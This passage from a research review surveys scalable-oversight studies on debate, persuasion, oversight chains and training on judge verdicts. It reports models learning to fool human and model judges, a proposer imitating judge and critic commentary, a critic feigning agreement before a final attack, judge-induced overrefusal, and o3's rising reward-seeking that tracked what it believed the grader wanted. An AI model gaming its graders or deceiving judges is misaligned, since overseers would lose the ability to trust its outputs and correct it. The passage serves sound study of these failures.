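E(g) = E(g₁) + α × (g − g₁),

where the slope α measures how much general ability helps in that role. Oversight gets easier with progress if the slope is steeper for Guards than for Houdinis. As the measure of general ability, they used the ratings from Chatbot Arena, which rest on people's preferences between models' answers. It is an awkward choice for this subject, since a persuasive model might earn a higher rating without being more capable.

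Engels and colleagues had models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to the early-2025 version of GPT-4o hold three-round debates. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models with greater general ability were better judges, but their debater ratings were about the same. The pattern was similar for the QuALITY stories and logic puzzles. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, more capable models were not much better in either role. Each set had only 20 questions.

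The flat line for debaters makes sense because both sides improve together and their gains largely cancel out. In the conversations about politics and conspiracies, by contrast, nobody argued back, and the more capable speakers moved people further. If the pattern holds, advances in models are more dangerous for a judge who hears one speaker than for a judge who hears two. But these debates depend on the speakers really opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

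They also calculate what happens when a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one, and so on. All the steps have to succeed. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success at each of n steps, then

overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In a hypothetical case, a judge has a 60% chance of successfully overseeing a much stronger model directly. Using two smaller steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would raise the overall chance to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). If each step had only a 75% chance, the overall chance would be 56%, and a single step would be better.

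For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate with the best number of steps is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% for finding the liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting a hidden flaw in a program and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half of the time, so a debate with a 51.7% success rate is almost useless. Its higher rate therefore doesn't show that debate is much safer than the other games, which a random player almost never wins. The success rates generally decline further as the gap grows, although the estimate for debate levels off near 50%.

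The exact figure deserves little weight. It assumes that the lines stay straight out to a gap of 400 points, but the models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274, from 1103 to 1377. The speakers were also instructed to lie rather than trained to deceive. The comparison of slopes is more useful, and other researchers can repeat it with current models.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

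Some researchers doubt that these effects will matter much outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental findings but calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and in the experiments the researchers had paid for it. The conversations with debaters and models lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot.

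The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a control group, by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. But participants were donating from a £1 bonus, and four and a half months later neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

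People also hesitate to act on what a model has told them. In the last conspiracy experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of participants who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory, even those by Claude, raised that share by less than nine points, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. Participants' private beliefs had shifted by similar amounts in both directions.

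Most of these obstacles don't protect a judge. A crowd worker who rates a model's answers has to read them, and a model judge processes whatever the developer gives it. The judge decides immediately, before the effect has had time to fade. A judge who works in private also won't be embarrassed by sharing a falsehood. In these respects, rating an answer is more like taking part in a laboratory experiment than following an election campaign.

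Other differences favour the judge. The participants in these experiments were members of the public, often with no particular knowledge of the subject, and Liu and colleagues banned them from searching the web. In the experiments with debaters, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a model. A professional judge would know whether an argument came from a model, could look things up and could demand shorter arguments or better evidence. It is uncertain how much this would help, since online research did little to help the freelancers in *Confirmation bias*.

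The measurements also come from people. A model judge can read 294 words as easily as 54, so volume may not affect it in the same way. Model judges have other weaknesses, though. For example, some small models favored arguments based on their position. The figures on debaters, quizzes and conspiracy theories therefore apply mainly to RLHF, where people supply the ratings, and give little basis for predicting how often a model judge in RLAIF would accept a stronger model's false claims.

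## What models learn when a judge's verdict is the reward

In most of the experiments so far, a judge's mistake had no effect beyond the verdict itself. When a developer uses verdicts as rewards, each mistake also makes the model slightly more likely to write whatever the judge wrongly accepted. The 2024 consultant experiments, which used best-of-N to select for persuasiveness, gave an early sign of the problem. Several teams have since trained models on verdicts and measured approval and correctness separately.

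### How approval and correctness come apart

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The strength of each adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and the judge accepts two. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted answers an advantage of about +1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58, so the model learns to write more wrong answers like the two that passed. If the rewards had come from an answer key, all eight answers would have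 scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from this problem.

If some of the eight answers are correct, the judge's verdicts can also teach the model something useful, provided that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, splits the judge's overall acceptance rate p into these two parts:

p = a × t + (1 − a) × f,

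where a is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the false positive rate. Before training, Zhou's model was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted about 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. This gives 0.20 + 0.52, or an acceptance rate of about 72%. Although the judge clearly preferred correct answers, about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

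The gap between the judge's acceptance rate, p, and the model's accuracy, a, can never exceed 1 − a, because the judge can at most accept every wrong answer. The gap can be at most 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time, but it can reach 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

### Human approval rose and correctness did not

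In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on human judges. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They tried two reward models, a general one based on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users and a task-specific one based on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments.

They also trained a small coding model on programming problems. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

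Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the story questions, with access to the text but only three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
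| Stories, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. To keep the false positive rates comparable, the team calculated them only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after training, so the increase in false positives did not come from a few gullible people. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, which means they had not become careless.

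After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read but tended to pass the tests people wrote. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% and did not fool the evaluator. Training on correctness instead made models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

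### A dispute about missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model being trained. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Since the model usually could not determine the answer and the reward models could not check it, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

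When they reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. With the new model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The lack of the full stories therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the older model or its instructions probably contributed to the decline in accuracy.

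Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check long documents. This is a reasonable scenario to study, but the team did not mention it in the original paper and presented the set-up as standard practice. The results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

The original results are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The human evaluators did have the text, and they still accepted far more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their corrected version, so nobody knows how convincing its remaining 28% of wrong answers were. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. They accept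 that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much the original experiment shows about standard training.

### Models that learn from a model's verdicts

When a model is the judge, training can raise the share of answers it accepts without making more of them correct. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, acceptance had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy was still about 20%.

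Zhou kept accuracy low by design, telling the model to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which left plenty of wrong answers to exploit. With reasoning allowed, the model was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and correctness after training was under 9 points. The 74-point gap shows how large the gap from judge hacking can get on problems that are hard for the model, but it would overstate the danger on problems the model can solve.

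The new mistakes also fooled judges that were not used in training. The false positive rate of Gemma 3 12B rose from 76% to 92%, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B from 57% to 77%. Even when Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Training a model to satisfy all three judges at once raised their joint false positive rate from 41% to 73%. The earlier results on panels had shown that models share many errors, and here the trained model learned to exploit those errors without being shown them.

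Having the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's answer worked much better. When Zhou merely instructed the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. A judge that really works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

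false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy.

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems on its own, which puts the limit at 7%. Using such independent verdicts as the reward kept the false positive rate at or near zero during training. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, but scalable oversight is mostly about problems the judge can't solve. On programming tasks, committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

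### Better judges, stricter judges

A better judge does slow the process down. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small Qwen2.5 models on similar mathematics problems with different judges. The results for the larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps were:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on new problems | Answers to new problems accepted | False positive rate in training |
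|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| Answer key | 61% → 65% | – | – |

Even the best judge in the table did no more than prevent a decline. It typically accepted mistakes like one in a solution to a problem about three people drawing pictures. Every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge only had to say whether the answer was correct, without solving the problem first.

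The judge's quality seemed to matter more than its lead over the model being trained. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7B judge had over the larger one, but it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Across 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling correct answers from wrong ones were fooled less badly (a rank correlation of −0.69). Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with so few combinations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. The smaller model also showed no clear gain when trained with the answer key, so the judges do not fully explain its lack of progress.

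Letting the judge reason may help too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, whereas those trained with small reasoning judges kept improving according to the much larger gpt-oss-120b. These tasks had no answer key, so the study used the larger model's approval in place of correctness. Zhou found that mistakes carry over to larger judges, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on that approval.

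A strict judge can also do damage. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a judge that rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model learned to answer "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of this kind. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. When the researchers blocked the refusal, the model named 94% of the capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten them. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

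Wrongly accepted answers did less harm in that experiment because the model memorised each one only for its own question. In the mathematics experiments, however, the judge also accepted more of the model's answers to new problems. A likely reason is that a convincing way of writing up a solution works on any problem, whereas a false fact about one capital doesn't help with questions about other capitals.

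### Training to win with and without an opponent

None of these models had an opponent during training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to win debates about QuALITY stories and separately trained a consultant that argued alone. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could not see the stories. Without further training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The team therefore first trained it on human verdicts to make it more sceptical and better calibrated.

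At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The team played out the rest of the debate from both and recorded the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer, r₁ for one speech and r₂ for the other. The model then learned to prefer the first speech with the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (r₁ − r₂))).

If one speech led to a judge confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target was about 80%. A plain comparison would have treated narrow and decisive wins the same. The debaters' rewards did not depend on the answer key.

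Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also raised the share of cases in which the consultant persuaded the judge from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy with the consultant did not improve.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, a drop that was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first. The debater's success also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it had not trained with (its win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98). The consultant's correlation was 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned the peculiarities of its training judge.

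Arnesen and colleagues then separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants together, with no replies to each other | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing the case for both answers accounted for seven of the nine points separating a debate from a single consultant. The other two might come from rebuttal, but might equally come from training, since the consultants in the third row had never trained against an opponent. In a further test, one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates.

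Rebuttal therefore did little to help the judge here, which fits poorly with the 2018 argument that a lie loses because someone refutes it. Having an opponent may still have mattered during training, since unsupported claims probably get less reward when the judge sees them next to a well-supported case. The debaters were small models and the judge depended on their quotations, so better evidence had an unusually large effect. Replies might matter more with more capable debaters or a judge who can see the full text.

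### A critic in training

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking when nothing is hidden from the judge. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. If the weaker judge gave a solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

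Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer increasingly wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed and added commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. This imitation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge also became more superficial, although it was not being trained, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

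With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, which is 4.7 points higher than training without a critic, and the critic closed about 45% of that gap.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important than the two extra points. On a task without known answers, a developer would see only the judge's approval rising and could not tell when to stop training. The timing matters less if the method's performance stays at its peak. The critic also slowed training, partly because half of the practice went into criticism.

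The critic was not especially honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept some dishonesty because they would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer.

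The method tolerates only limited dishonesty. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became very long, the critic won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a set limit of between 50 and 150 words. This stopped the collapse, but short critiques can't always explain a subtle error.

### What else the critic experiment tried

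To test a much weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning in advance and limited its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Judge hacking became faster, and the critic often invented quotations or errors. Letting the proposer answer the critique made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critic, though a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. This is some of the best evidence that rebuttal can help, although the replies were aggressive and the team was unhappy with their quality.

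Other remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one led to faster hacking than using no remedy. Forcing the proposer to write numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than using no critic, and neither was allowing debates to end in a draw.

The team also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, to see whether the reward would override the instruction. It did, with and without a critic, and peak accuracy was about the same as under normal instructions. Apparently the proposer could earn the judge's approval more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This was a mild test, though, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one merely told to give wrong answers.

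In a separate experiment, the team rewarded the critic according to the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict. So even a critic with the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues consider necessary can have trouble convincing the judge. This may explain why accuracy never reached the level of training with the answer key.

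### Why another trained critic talked the judge out of correct answers

Wells and colleagues reported a similar experiment in July 2026, which produced the harsh critic mentioned earlier that turned a weak judge against correct solutions. The proposer's solutions still improved during training, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with the critic than without one.

The proposer could still learn because its reward depends on how its solutions compare with each other. Suppose the critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 20% for correct solutions and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. Correct solutions still get more reward on average, so training favours them. But a developer who also used those verdicts to check finished work would reject most of the correct solutions.

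Problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its problems, and they suspect that this is why its reasoning had to be cut short. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report and can increase its reward only by attacking correct solutions. In the Gemini experiment, more than a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so honest criticism was rewarded more often.

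The word limit is the best-supported explanation. Wells and colleagues allowed considerably longer critiques, and Kenton and colleagues saw much the same failure in their own set-up when they removed the limit.

Their critic also always spoke last. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to feign agreement at first and attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. But the critic spoke last in Kenton's main experiment too, and the judge remained reliable. Speaking last is an advantage for the critic, but it seems to do serious damage only when combined with another factor, such as a weak judge or long critiques.

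The judges differed as well. Wells and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, as the judge. With a stronger judge, the same problem developed more slowly. They published results from only one run of each version, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study these questions, without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker open model then read each critique and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

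The team then calculated what best-of-n selection would choose. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (50) in the judge's eyes, the chance of selecting the one with rank k is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 10, the judge's favourite comes up about 18% of the time, compared with 2% in a random draw. Selection for the critic instead favours the critiques that lower the judge's opinion most. Since both calculations use the same samples, the team could vary the pressure on the proposer and on the critic independently.

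Selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest raised approval but lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a critique reduced or removed this effect. On ARC-AGI puzzles, selection by the judge without a critique raised accuracy by about 20 points. A rebuttal from the proposer helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary critiques by a model that had only been given instructions. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that critics only helped if they learned alongside the proposer. However, selection among 50 samples can't teach a proposer anything that carries over from one problem to the next. In real training, the proposer has thousands of attempts to discover what gets past a fixed critic, so the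 critic may gradually become less useful.

The data are also too limited to rule out a small benefit from better critiques. The main results come from 28 problems, the critic could not reason before writing, and the judge gave its verdict in a single token. Arcadia Alignment suggest that an optimised critic might matter more on harder problems, or once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary critic. Testing this by the same method would be expensive, because it took more than 50,000 model calls per problem when rebuttals were included.

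### Learning what the grader wants

Some of these models may only have picked up habits that judges reward. More worryingly, a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task properly, as long as the grader rewards good work.

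To separate the two, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed by training copies of it on two different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that could only be completed by breaking an explicit promise. If a model's behavior doesn't depend on what it believes the grader prefers, the two copies should behave alike, apart from any influence of their beliefs about the leadership.

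They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Beliefs about the grader also increasingly influenced harmless choices of programming style across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the strength of the trend varied. The influence changed comparatively little when the researchers instead set users' preferences against developers', so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its tests. Its behaviour shifted 86 points towards the grader's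 supposed preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These experiments did not measure whether o3 became better at defending wrong answers, and its training relied largely on automated checks rather than a judge that could be persuaded. But the result matters for judges too, because a reward-seeking model could adapt to whichever judge it predicts will evaluate it. By contrast, a model that has learned only one judge's weaknesses may fail with another, as the consultant in Arnesen's experiment partly did.

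A model could also do well on a test of honesty because it believes that the testers reward honesty, as the 9% in the table suggests. Højmark and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, training against any bad behaviour found, might then only teach the model more about what graders want. They studied o3 without the usual later safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. It is uncertain whether safety training removes reward-seeking or only hides it, since both outcomes could look the same in an ordinary evaluation.
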